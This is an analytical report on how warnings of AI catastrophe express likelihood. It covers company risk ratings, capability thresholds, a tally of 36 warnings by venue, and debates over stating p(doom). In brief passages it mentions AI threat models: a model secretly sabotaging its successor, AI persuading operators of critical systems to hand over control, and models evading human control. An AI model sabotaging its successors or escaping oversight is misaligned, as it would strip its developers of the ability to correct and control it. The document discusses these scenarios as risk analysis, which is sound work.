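| Likelihood | "Low" | Over 10% |
| Whose view | The company's | His own |

If "low" meant, for example, a 0.5% chance of extinction through misaligned actions by present models, Hubinger's estimate would require a chance of more than 9.5% from everything else, including all the models that companies will build over the next ten years. Someone who expects those models to be far more powerful could easily believe both claims. Hubinger evidently does, since he has called the risk from current models "low" himself.

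Anthropic had combined similar views in one section of its February report. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough. But a few pages apart from that rating, it warned that AI might surpass people in a broad range of abilities within the next few years. It also called a major, lasting shift in global power "at least plausible" once AI could do nearly everything that human researchers do in key fields. Among other things, it worried that humanity might lose control over civilisation entirely.

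The two claims are compatible because Anthropic's rating doesn't cover future models and Hubinger doesn't expect today's models to kill everyone. Readers could still see a conflict if they took "low" to describe the whole situation. Mowshowitz thought it would be good for Anthropic to include estimates of the risk from future models in its reports. Until it does, the ratings won't give the company's official view of the danger Hubinger described.

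Present and future risks are still connected, because companies use today's models to build tomorrow's. In its assessment, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model could secretly sabotage its successor. Even a model that does exactly what its makers ask could bring dangerous AI closer by speeding up research. In February Anthropic acknowledged that its work might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, and called this and similar effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. According to International Business Times, Anthropic wrote in its August assessment that it was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration" and was less confident than before in its rating for automated research. A company's models could therefore deserve a low risk rating while its work as a whole adds considerably to the danger Hubinger had in mind.

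### Capability levels and the European code

The categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are even further from probabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI sorts models by their capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far short of extinction.

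OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" capability levels determine which safeguards it needs, and they have no deadline or numerical range. They describe a model's abilities before safeguards, not how likely a disaster is once those safeguards are in place, so "Critical" does not mean that catastrophe is likely. A "Critical" model that only a few closely monitored employees can use might be less likely to cause harm than a "High" model available to millions of people without adequate safeguards.

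Anthropic uses capability thresholds as well as risk ratings. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers can't tell from a yes-or-no threshold how close a model is to crossing it unless the company adds a comment like the one quoted here.

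The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies describe the likelihood of harm in words instead of numbers. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Those that accept its chapter on safety and security promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, including loss of control. The estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company can give a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

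A company may therefore express a risk as "low", provided it also does the analysis that the code requires. This flexibility has some justification, because a company required to give a percentage might give one that nobody there believed. But under this rule, two companies could also rate the same danger "low" while having in mind probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

### How readers interpret likelihood words

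Climate scientists have tried to solve this problem by giving their likelihood terms fixed probability ranges. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand these definitions. They gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the official range, even when people could consult the definitions. People tended to interpret the words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable.

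Budescu and his colleagues found the same tendency in a larger study of 24 countries and 17 languages, published in 2014. They also tested a remedy, printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence. Readers then interpreted the terms more closely to their official definitions and distinguished better between them. A table of definitions elsewhere in the document helped much less.

These experiments used sentences about the climate, and the results may not apply exactly to AI. Anthropic's ratings also describe a risk, which combines probability with harm, so they are easier to misinterpret than "very unlikely". If the tendency carries over, many readers will assume that "very low" means a higher probability than the company intended. Others may reasonably borrow a definition from another field and also assume too high a probability. For example, the IPCC's scale would classify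 a 9% chance of human extinction as "very unlikely", although very few people would call it a very low risk.

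## The count by venue and over time

Of 36 prominent warnings from 2014 to early October 2026, 11 (31%) give the author's own probability of an AI catastrophe. Only four of the 11 clearly give a probability that everyone will die. Only two of those include a deadline, Hubinger's post and Hinton's BBC interview, both from the same week of September 2026. The share of warnings with a number varies far more by venue than by period. Eight of the 11 numbers come from personal remarks, and none come from joint statements, official reports or company documents.

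### The 36 documents

| Warning | Date | Worst outcome | Likelihood claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Books and essays** | | | |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | 2014 | Existential catastrophe | Default claim, reported number |
| *Human Compatible* (Russell) | 2019 | Loss of control | Default claim |
| *The Precipice* (Ord) | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Stated: 1 in 10 |
| "AGI Ruin" (Yudkowsky) | June 2022 | Extinction | Conditional claim, verbal likelihood |
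| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 2025 | Extinction | Conditional claim |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei) | January 2026 | Several kinds of catastrophe | No likelihood |
| *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki) | September 2026 | Loss of control | No likelihood |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei) | September 2026 | Something going seriously wrong | No likelihood |
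| *We Won't Know the Answers* (Irving) | October 2026 | Extinction | Stated: about 50% |
| **Analytic reports** | | | |
| Carlsmith's report | 2021 | Existential catastrophe | Stated: about 5% |
| **Joint statements** | | | |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Loss of control, replacement by AI | No likelihood |
| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | Extinction | No likelihood |
| *Science* paper | May 2024 | Extinction | No likelihood |
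| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | Extinction | No likelihood |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Loss of control | Verbal likelihood |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Extinction | No likelihood |
| **Personal remarks** | | | |
| Hinton's best-known estimate | 2023 or later | Extinction or "catastrophe" | Stated: 10–20% |
| Musk | Undated | Death of everyone, in one report | Stated: 10–20% |
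| Yampolskiy | Undated | "Doom" | Stated: 99.99% |
| Bengio on Russian roulette | Undated | Left to the reader | No likelihood |
| Christiano's LessWrong post | 2023 | Takeover, mass death, a ruined future | Stated: 22%, 20%, 46% |
| Amodei at an Axios event | 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | Stated: 25% |
| Bengio's testimony in Canada | March 2026 | Models that evade human control | No likelihood |
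| Hinton to Mallaby | By August 2026 | Extinction | Stated: 50% |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Extinction | No likelihood |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Stated: over 10% |
| Marks | September 2026 | Extinction or similar | No likelihood |
| Christiano on joining OpenAI's board | September 2026 | Permanent loss of control | Conditional claim, verbal likelihood |
| Hinton on Newsnight | September 2026 | Extinction | Stated: 10% |
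| **Official reports** | | | |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm | Verbal likelihood |
| International report, interim | May 2024 | Loss of control | No likelihood |
| International report | January 2025 | Extinction, in some experts' view | Experts' verbal likelihoods |
| International report | 2026 | Loss of control | No likelihood |
| **Company documents** | | | |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | 2025 | Later catastrophe | Verbal likelihood |
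| Anthropic's risk report | February 2026 | Catastrophe | Verbal likelihood |
| Anthropic's risk assessment | August 2026 | Catastrophe | Verbal likelihood |

The list involves some judgment calls. It omits three joint letters that name no existential outcome in their own words (the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter and the two mathematicians' appeals of September 2026) and the resignation posts by Leike and Sharma, which expressed alarm but were less specific. It also omits three lesser-known analyses, by Hadshar, by Scher and colleagues, and by Cappelen and colleagues. None of these eight states its authors' own probability, so adding them would lower the share to 11 of 44, or 25%.

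Excluding seven of the documents would raise the share to 11 of 29, or 38%. Four of them are borderline as warnings about existential catastrophe: Amodei's September essay, the July letter from AI company employees, the Bletchley Declaration and Bengio's testimony. The other three are the Anthropic reports, which are mostly reassuring about present models.

### Totals by venue and period

The last column uses a looser rule, under which a reported number or a verbal likelihood also counts. Default and conditional claims still don't count on their own, nor do words such as "could" and "potential".

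| Venue | Number stated, before 2023 | Number stated, 2023 onwards | Number stated, total | Looser rule, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book or essay | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Analytic report | 1 of 1 | No documents | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Joint statement | No documents | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Personal remark | No documents | 8 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Official report | No documents | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
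| Company document | No documents | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 2 of 5 | 9 of 31 | 11 of 36 | 20 of 36 |

The later period includes the three undated remarks, by Musk, Yampolskiy and Bengio. Irving's text counts as an essay because of where it appeared, but it could also fit among the personal remarks because he spoke only for himself.

The looser rule raises the total from 31% to 56%. Company documents change the most, from none to all three, because Anthropic always rates the risk but never gives a figure. Official reports rise from none to half, though the Bletchley Declaration is a doubtful case because its phrase "substantial risks" is ambiguous. *Superintelligence* qualifies because Bostrom quotes a survey. The count for personal remarks hardly changes, since people speaking for themselves usually gave either a number or no likelihood.

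Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reported. If the letter repeated the 10%, it would count under the looser rule but not under the strict one, because Jones would be repeating the number without adopting it.

### The same people in different venues

Joint statements might lack numbers because their signers dislike giving probabilities, or because the format discourages it. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, since the venues involve different people. Comparing what one person said in two venues at about the same time helps, because that person's beliefs and attitude to probability should be nearly the same in both.

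| Person | With a number | Without a number | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Newsnight interview, September 2026 | Paper by Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Under a month |
| Bengio | Interview, 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Under a year |
| Christiano | LessWrong post, 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Under a year |
| Amodei | Axios event, 2025 | *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | About four months |
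| Hubinger | Reply to Coxon, September 2026 | Follow-up on present models, September 2026 | Very short |

People who give a probability in one venue may omit it in another without having changed their minds. Hinton is the clearest example. In the same month, he accepted a figure of 10% on television and co-wrote a paper that said only that AI "could potentially" lead to extinction. In 2023, Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%, according to the If Anyone Builds It website. That year he also signed the one-sentence statement, which gives no probability.

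Amodei's case is slightly weaker because his views could have changed in four months. But he wrote in the January essay that he wasn't trying to communicate likelihood, which sounds more like a decision about how to write than a loss of confidence in his 25%. Hubinger's case is little evidence about venue, because both of his posts were on X and were about different systems.

Longer gaps between statements make the comparison unreliable. Bengio gave no number to Canadian legislators in March 2026, but that was about three years after his 20% estimate, and he may have revised it or stopped trusting it. In October 2025 he had also told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark quoted by Fortune, that building machines smarter than people, with goals of self-preservation, was "like creating a competitor to humanity". That remark contains no probability either, so a move from interviews to parliamentary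 testimony can't be the whole explanation.

Christiano's posts of 2023 and September 2026 are both personal remarks, but only the earlier one has numbers, so venue doesn't explain the difference. His new position on OpenAI's board doesn't fully explain it either, since he gave numbers again in a lecture two months later.

The If Anyone Builds It website quotes 11 signers of the 2023 statement, which contains no probability. Nine of the 11 gave one elsewhere. They include Hinton, Bengio and Christiano, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher (70%), and Dan Hendrycks, who organised the statement (over 80%). But the site was partly meant to collect p(doom) figures, so it was more likely to quote people who had given one. It also names 16 other signers without quoting them. If none of the 16 had ever given a number, the share would be 9 of 27.

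The quotations also suggest that venue matters partly because interviewers ask for a probability, while nobody asks the signers of an open letter for one. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said about 20% when an interviewer asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Jan Leike adopted a range his interviewer had just suggested, more than 10% and less than 90%.

### Warnings from 6 to 17 September 2026

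The list probably over-represents personal remarks with numbers. One way to reduce this bias is to choose a period first and then include everyone who warned publicly during it, whether or not they gave a probability. The period from 6 to 17 September 2026 covers Pachocki's essay, Coxon's resignation and the responses to it.

| Person | Form | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Essay | None |
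| Coxon | Post and interviews | None |
| Hubinger | Post | Over 10% |
| Marks | Post | None |
| Christiano | Post | None |
| Amodei | Essay | None |
| Hinton | Interview | 10% |

Two of these seven people gave a number. Without the two essays, the count is two of five, compared with six of eight for the personal remarks from other dates. We would expect this difference if older remarks without numbers had dropped out of the record, although samples this small could differ by chance.

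Coxon had several chances to give a probability. He told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction and told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. In the remarks the article quotes, he is much more specific about dates than about probabilities.

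The seven warnings aren't independent. Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, and Hinton's 10% closely matched Hubinger's figure. Without Hubinger's post, there might have been no numbers in those 12 days. The tally is also incomplete. It omits, for example, the briefing on AI's dangers that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning for the following week, according to Axios.

### Why lists of p(doom) values can't show a trend

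Several websites collect people's p(doom) values. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that includes 22 individuals and several surveys, along with comparisons such as a round of Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The list only includes people who have given a p(doom), so Coxon and Marks, who haven't given one, can't appear on it, however widely people read their warnings.

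We need the share of warnings that state a probability to tell whether the practice has become more common. A list of the warnings that do so gives only the numerator of that share. If 10 of 20 warnings stated a probability in one year and 40 of 200 did six years later, the number would have quadrupled while the share fell from 50% to 20%.

Lists can't reliably show whether people have become more worried either, because new people join and the compilers may keep only one figure for each person. Comparing one person's estimates over time works better. In 2023 Hendrycks put his p(doom) above 80% and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. This is evidence that his estimate rose, but it doesn't show whether giving numbers had become more common, because he gave one for both years.

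*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists five estimates in a table headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". The heading is presumably a joke, but many of the people who warned the public that month gave no figure. This report would count one of the five entries, Sam Altman's ">0%", only as a verbal likelihood.

### Earlier compilations

People were collecting probabilities of catastrophe well before the term p(doom) became popular. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter first published as a paper in 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard to compare the methods behind them. They found that researchers often relied on badly made estimates even when better ones existed. They mention that Yampolskiy had extrapolated from past AI failures to future ones without calculating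 a probability. He now appears near the top of p(doom) lists, so his practice also seems to differ between research and public remarks.

*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) combines many of those claims with figures from podcasts, forum posts and Ord's book. It includes only numerical estimates, which Aird thought were probably much more useful for decisions than words like "plausible". He warned that the people who make such estimates are usually the most concerned about the subject. The estimates also aren't very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures.

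A copy of Aird's spreadsheet from May 2020 has nine entries for AI. Two are surveys and one is a rebuttal of Ord, with an estimate of 0.05%. The other six date from 2014 to 2020.

| Who | Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014 | 33%, 40% or 50% | Humanity not surviving AI |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | 0–10% | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years |
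| Christiano | 2019 | About 10% | Value of the future lost through failure to align AI |
| Ord | 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2020 | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

AI researchers stated probabilities throughout the years for which the main table has few documents, but mostly in interviews that few outsiders heard. Christiano said in his interview that he had "made up" the 10% figure. If these interviews had been as prominent as later ones, the table would have several more probabilities from before 2023, and the contrast with the later period would be smaller.

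None of these compilations can show what share of warnings include a number. Beard, his co-authors and Aird were looking for estimates, so they had no reason to record a book or letter without one. Aird last updated his database on 1 May 2023, four weeks before the one-sentence statement appeared.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which hosts a later version of the database, advises caution in using such estimates "in a highly public context". The centre's *Key concepts* explains that people can easily sensationalise them, even when the original coverage is responsible. Institutions tend to avoid numbers in documents meant for the public, but individuals give them most often in interviews and posts, where there is the least room for explanation and the most risk of sensational headlines.

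### Three explanations of the pattern

The number of warnings that state a probability has risen from two before 2023 to nine since, but their share has fallen from 40% to 29%. The evidence for a shift toward explicit probabilities is stronger if we count only figures that clearly refer to everyone dying. There are none before 2023 and four since, three of them from September and October 2026. However, two of the four are Hinton's, and they differ by a factor of five, so this is thin evidence of a general change in practice.

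The falling share of warnings that state a probability may reflect a change in the types of document on the list rather than in individual authors' habits. Under the looser rule the fall is larger, from four of five documents to 16 of 31. The earlier documents are all books, essays or analytic reports. The 13 joint, official and company documents on the list all date from after 2022, and none states a probability. Adding them lowers the overall share even if people writing alone state probabilities as often as before.

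Only books and essays allow a direct comparison between the periods, and the share of them stating a probability fell from one in four to one in five. One more essay with a number in the later period would have turned that fall into a rise, so the table doesn't show whether authors have become more or less willing to state probabilities.

The remaining hypothesis, that the use of numbers depends on venue, fits the table much better. Eight of the 13 personal remarks contain a number, compared with three of the 23 warnings made elsewhere. Press lists may have helped preserve three of those eight, the undated or loosely dated estimates by Hinton, Musk and Yampolskiy, but without them five of the remaining ten personal remarks still contain a number.

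The sharpest division is between individuals and groups. Of the 23 documents by one or two people, including the books, essays, Carlsmith's report and personal remarks, 11 give a probability. None of the 13 joint statements, official reports and company documents does. If the 11 documents with probabilities were a random selection from all 36, the chance that all of them would be by individuals would be about 0.2%. That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because the documents aren't independent and this grouping was suggested by the results. Still, Hinton, Bengio and Christiano all left their numbers out when they signed something with other people.

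The gap between groups and individuals is much smaller under the looser rule, with groups expressing a likelihood in six of 13 documents and individuals in 14 of 23. When groups on this list describe how likely a catastrophe is, as they do particularly in company reports, they always use words rather than numbers.

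## Does a warning need a probability?

Of the 36 warnings in the count, 25 don't include their authors' own probability of catastrophe. Some critics think the omission weakens a warning, because nobody can tell how seriously to take a danger without knowing how likely it is. Other critics object to the 11 warnings that contain a number, because they think nobody knows enough to estimate the probability of human extinction. If both groups are right, it's hard to see how anyone could give a good warning.

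### Possibility and threat inflation

The case against leaving out the likelihood has four premises:

1. Someone who warns of extinction without giving a likelihood claims only that it is possible.
2. Almost any disaster is possible, so possibility alone can't show which dangers should come first.
3. Governments have limited money and attention, so they have to rank dangers.
4. People who hear of a terrible possibility tend to supply a likelihood themselves, and it is usually too high.

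If these premises are true, warnings that don't give a likelihood invite what security scholars call threat inflation. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, an essay collection edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, defines this as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". A common example is the US government's case for invading Iraq in 2003. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) argues that the case succeeded because the Bush administration withheld or manipulated information that would have weakened it.

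People can exaggerate a threat without lying. Lin (2012) describes how the United States built weapons it didn't need because it lacked good information about the number of enemy missiles. Many intelligence analysts think they have a duty to present the worst case, so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be, but the worst case is rarely the most likely one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes deliberate threat inflation from genuine emphasis on a threat. As an example of the harm the politics of threat can do, it says the Truman administration's focus on communism as a global danger fuelled the rise of Senator Joseph McCarthy, and political opponents unfairly targeted members of that administration.

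A Cato Institute essay explains why the temptation to sound alarming is strong in American politics. Many agencies, committees and interest groups can block a policy change, and a sense of crisis helps overcome their resistance. People who want governments to restrict AI face the same obstacles, so even if they're sincere, they have the same reason to sound as alarming as possible.

Schneier, who signed the one-sentence statement on AI in 2023 and later had second thoughts, criticized "possibilistic thinking" about terrorism in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). He complained that people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. This reasoning considers only one side of a decision, so it can support opposite policies. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant a country could run short of electricity. A new AI model could help someone cause a pandemic or help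 scientists stop one, and knowing that both are possible doesn't help a government decide which to plan for.

Schneier also thinks anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Both sides of the AI debate can use this rule, because a company that builds superintelligence would change the world and a government that forbids it would change the law.

Giving a number doesn't reliably prevent exaggeration. In *The Danger of False Peril*, an article about avoiding threat inflation, Stigler (2016) recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even", an estimate Stigler says may have been too pessimistic. He then describes it as a high risk of a nuclear exchange, although Kennedy's odds were for war with the Soviet Union, a less severe outcome.

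### Clarke's defence of worst-case thinking

In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke objects to equating reason with probabilistic thinking. He thinks people should do more worst-case thinking, which means also considering what would happen if an unlikely disaster occurred. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says airline passengers know that a crash is very unlikely but also know what serious trouble at thirty thousand feet would mean, and he thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. He also points out that nobody who buys life insurance expects to die that day, yet people call those who go without it irresponsible.

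In *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), Clarke adds that there are too few comparable large disasters to form a meaningful statistical distribution. He presents possibilistic thinking as a complement to probability and says it doesn't ignore likelihood. This position is more modest than the one Schneier attacks, so he and Schneier disagree less than they seem to.

The insurance example works because the precaution is cheap. A healthy thirty-year-old would be wrong to spend half her salary on a year's life insurance, but explaining why requires at least a rough probability of death. Clarke's example of New Orleans is more persuasive. He had outlined a possible flood there before Hurricane Katrina, and he says that engineers already knew how to prevent the flooding and social scientists knew how many residents would stay behind. Officials who understood the hazard and the remedy could act without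 precise odds, but people disagree about both the hazard and the remedy for AI.

### What warnings without a number claim

Many warnings express more than a possibility without giving a number. Of the 25 warnings without the author's own probability, 11 include a claim about what will happen by default, a conditional claim, a likelihood in words or someone else's number. The weakest premise is therefore that a warning without a likelihood expresses only a possibility.

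For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the default trajectory of AI development has "an unacceptably high likelihood of leading to human extinction". Readers learn that the researchers consider the risk too high to accept, but not what level of risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might call a 0.1% chance unacceptably high, and someone who thinks extinction is almost certain might use the same phrase. Readers therefore can't use the claim to compare AI with other unacceptable risks.

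Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, which is much stronger than claiming that everyone could die. A government ranking AI against pandemics would still need to know how likely someone is to build superintelligence. But a government deciding whether to permit it could use the claim directly, because its decision helps determine whether anyone builds it. Critics can also dispute the claim without a percentage. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions.

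The signers of the one-sentence statement ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without giving a likelihood, which the argument says is impossible. They gave no reasons for the ranking, so a reader has to trust them or look for arguments elsewhere. Even Coxon, who wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone, made an extremely strong ranking by adding that no other human activity is as dangerous.

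The premise does fit some warnings. Amodei said in his January 2026 essay that he wasn't trying to communicate likelihood, and the *Science* paper said only that unchecked progress "could" end in extinction. Readers of such warnings may well fill in a likelihood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has found that people greatly overestimate the likelihood of a worst case if it is shocking enough. Stating the likelihood in words only partly solves this problem, because readers of climate reports interpreted even carefully defined terms as closer to 50% than their definitions.

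### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, take the opposite view. The two computer scientists published the essay in 2024 and reissued it with a new preface in 2026. Their argument also has four premises:

1. A government should base costly policies on a probability only if someone can justify that probability to people who doubt it.
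2. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts.
3. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have none of these.
4. People nevertheless treat a number as more authoritative than a judgment in words.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates mislead policymakers and that governments shouldn't rely on them. Their first premise, which is partly about democracy, is that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, restricting the open release of AI models, for instance, would definitely harm people who benefit from open models in order to reduce a speculative risk.

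Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

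Even plenty of data may not be enough for a reliable probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolated the trend in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to estimate the probability of one killing everyone within fifty years, and got 3 in a billion. He warns readers not to take this seriously, because no attack in the data came close to that size, and a slight bend in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

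A probability estimate can sometimes rest on a reliable theory instead of past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects an asteroid's size with the damage it causes. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these estimates don't address whether people will lose control of it.

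Narayanan and Kapoor found the same weakness in the written reasoning from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Participants speculated that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet to help its computers run faster. These scenarios are reasonable to consider, but participants had no special evidence for them, and their estimates varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero for Narayanan and Kapoor to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

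### Can a track record help?

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain their methods, provided they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this won't work for warnings of human extinction from AI, partly because skill may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record wouldn't be enough to convince us.

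Overestimating the probability of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The two forecasters differ only on very unlikely events, and their scores differ so little there that luck has a much larger effect.

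Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that this kind of overestimate is undetectable, because one can check the very low forecasts separately. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If the forecasts are right, about five should happen. If each disaster really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will, and the mistake will be obvious. But a good record on 500 ordinary disasters might not carry over to extinction from AI, so this check only partly answers their objection.

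Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People may join the field because they already believe AI is extremely powerful, and some use a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. They admit forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

The format of the question also affects people's estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with members of the public, which titotal quotes, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when people answered in percentages but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. For extinction from any cause, the median in odds was 1 in 15 million.

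Readers may not take a stated probability literally. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather people stated their concern directly, and they call the one-sentence statement on extinction "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with it.

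In their 2026 preface, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that numerical forecasts are generally good and that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Their warning about these particular forecasts was mainly for the policymakers who receive them. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) called it "wildly irresponsible" for Hubinger to publish a figure of over 10% without supporting data or a model, since the public would take it for an expert estimate. Gold didn't object to warnings themselves, and thought people could explain how AI might go wrong without inventing a number.

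### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, had already pointed out that a risk can be real even if nobody can estimate it. Nobody can say precisely how likely synthetic biology is to cause a catastrophe, but that is no reason to ignore the possibility. Marcus finds it hard to imagine how AI could kill everyone, so he isn't especially worried about extinction, but he doesn't trust his imagination as a guide.

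Marcus's point is right, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that the risk might be real and object to using the estimates to justify policy. It counts against people who conclude that a risk without a reliable estimate must be small.

An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, challenged them more directly, arguing that stated numbers make it possible to hold forecasters accountable. If someone says a war "may" happen, it is hard to prove them wrong later. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January 2022. It reached 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while some news outlets were still predicting no war.

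The comparison with extinction is limited, because events settled the Ukraine question within months. Harford makes a similar point about Philip Tetlock's method for avoiding vague predictions, which is to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of human extinction that came true. People can still test forecasts about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as progress in AI capabilities, and give less weight to anyone who is repeatedly surprised. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting such milestones, so they and the Metaculus employee disagree mainly about how much a record on milestones helps in judging forecasts of the catastrophe itself.

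The employee also argued that numbers help people explain how new evidence would change their minds. One of the employee's examples unintentionally showed that numbers also make inconsistencies easier to find. In it, someone puts AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the overall figure. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the person had called both events "very unlikely", though consistent estimates can still be wrong.

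### Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom)

Marcus attended a workshop where the icebreaker was to say one's name and p(doom). Yudkowsky dislikes this sort of habit. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the number to an astrological sign and says that treating it as part of someone's identity makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying questions. He had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping predicted dates for AI at parties, and thinks p(doom) has replaced them.

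Yudkowsky isn't objecting that the risk is too speculative, since he regards extinction as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. One of his reasons is that a useful estimate should depend on what people do. Another is that most people haven't had the training in calibration they would need to give a meaningful figure. (A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely actually happen.)

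He also thinks the intuitions behind the number are closer to rough log-odds, and that forcing them into a percentage can distort them. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, the distance from 1% to 10% is the same as from 90% to 99%, since the odds rise elevenfold in both cases. Someone may know roughly where they are on this scale without being able to choose between 90% and 99%.

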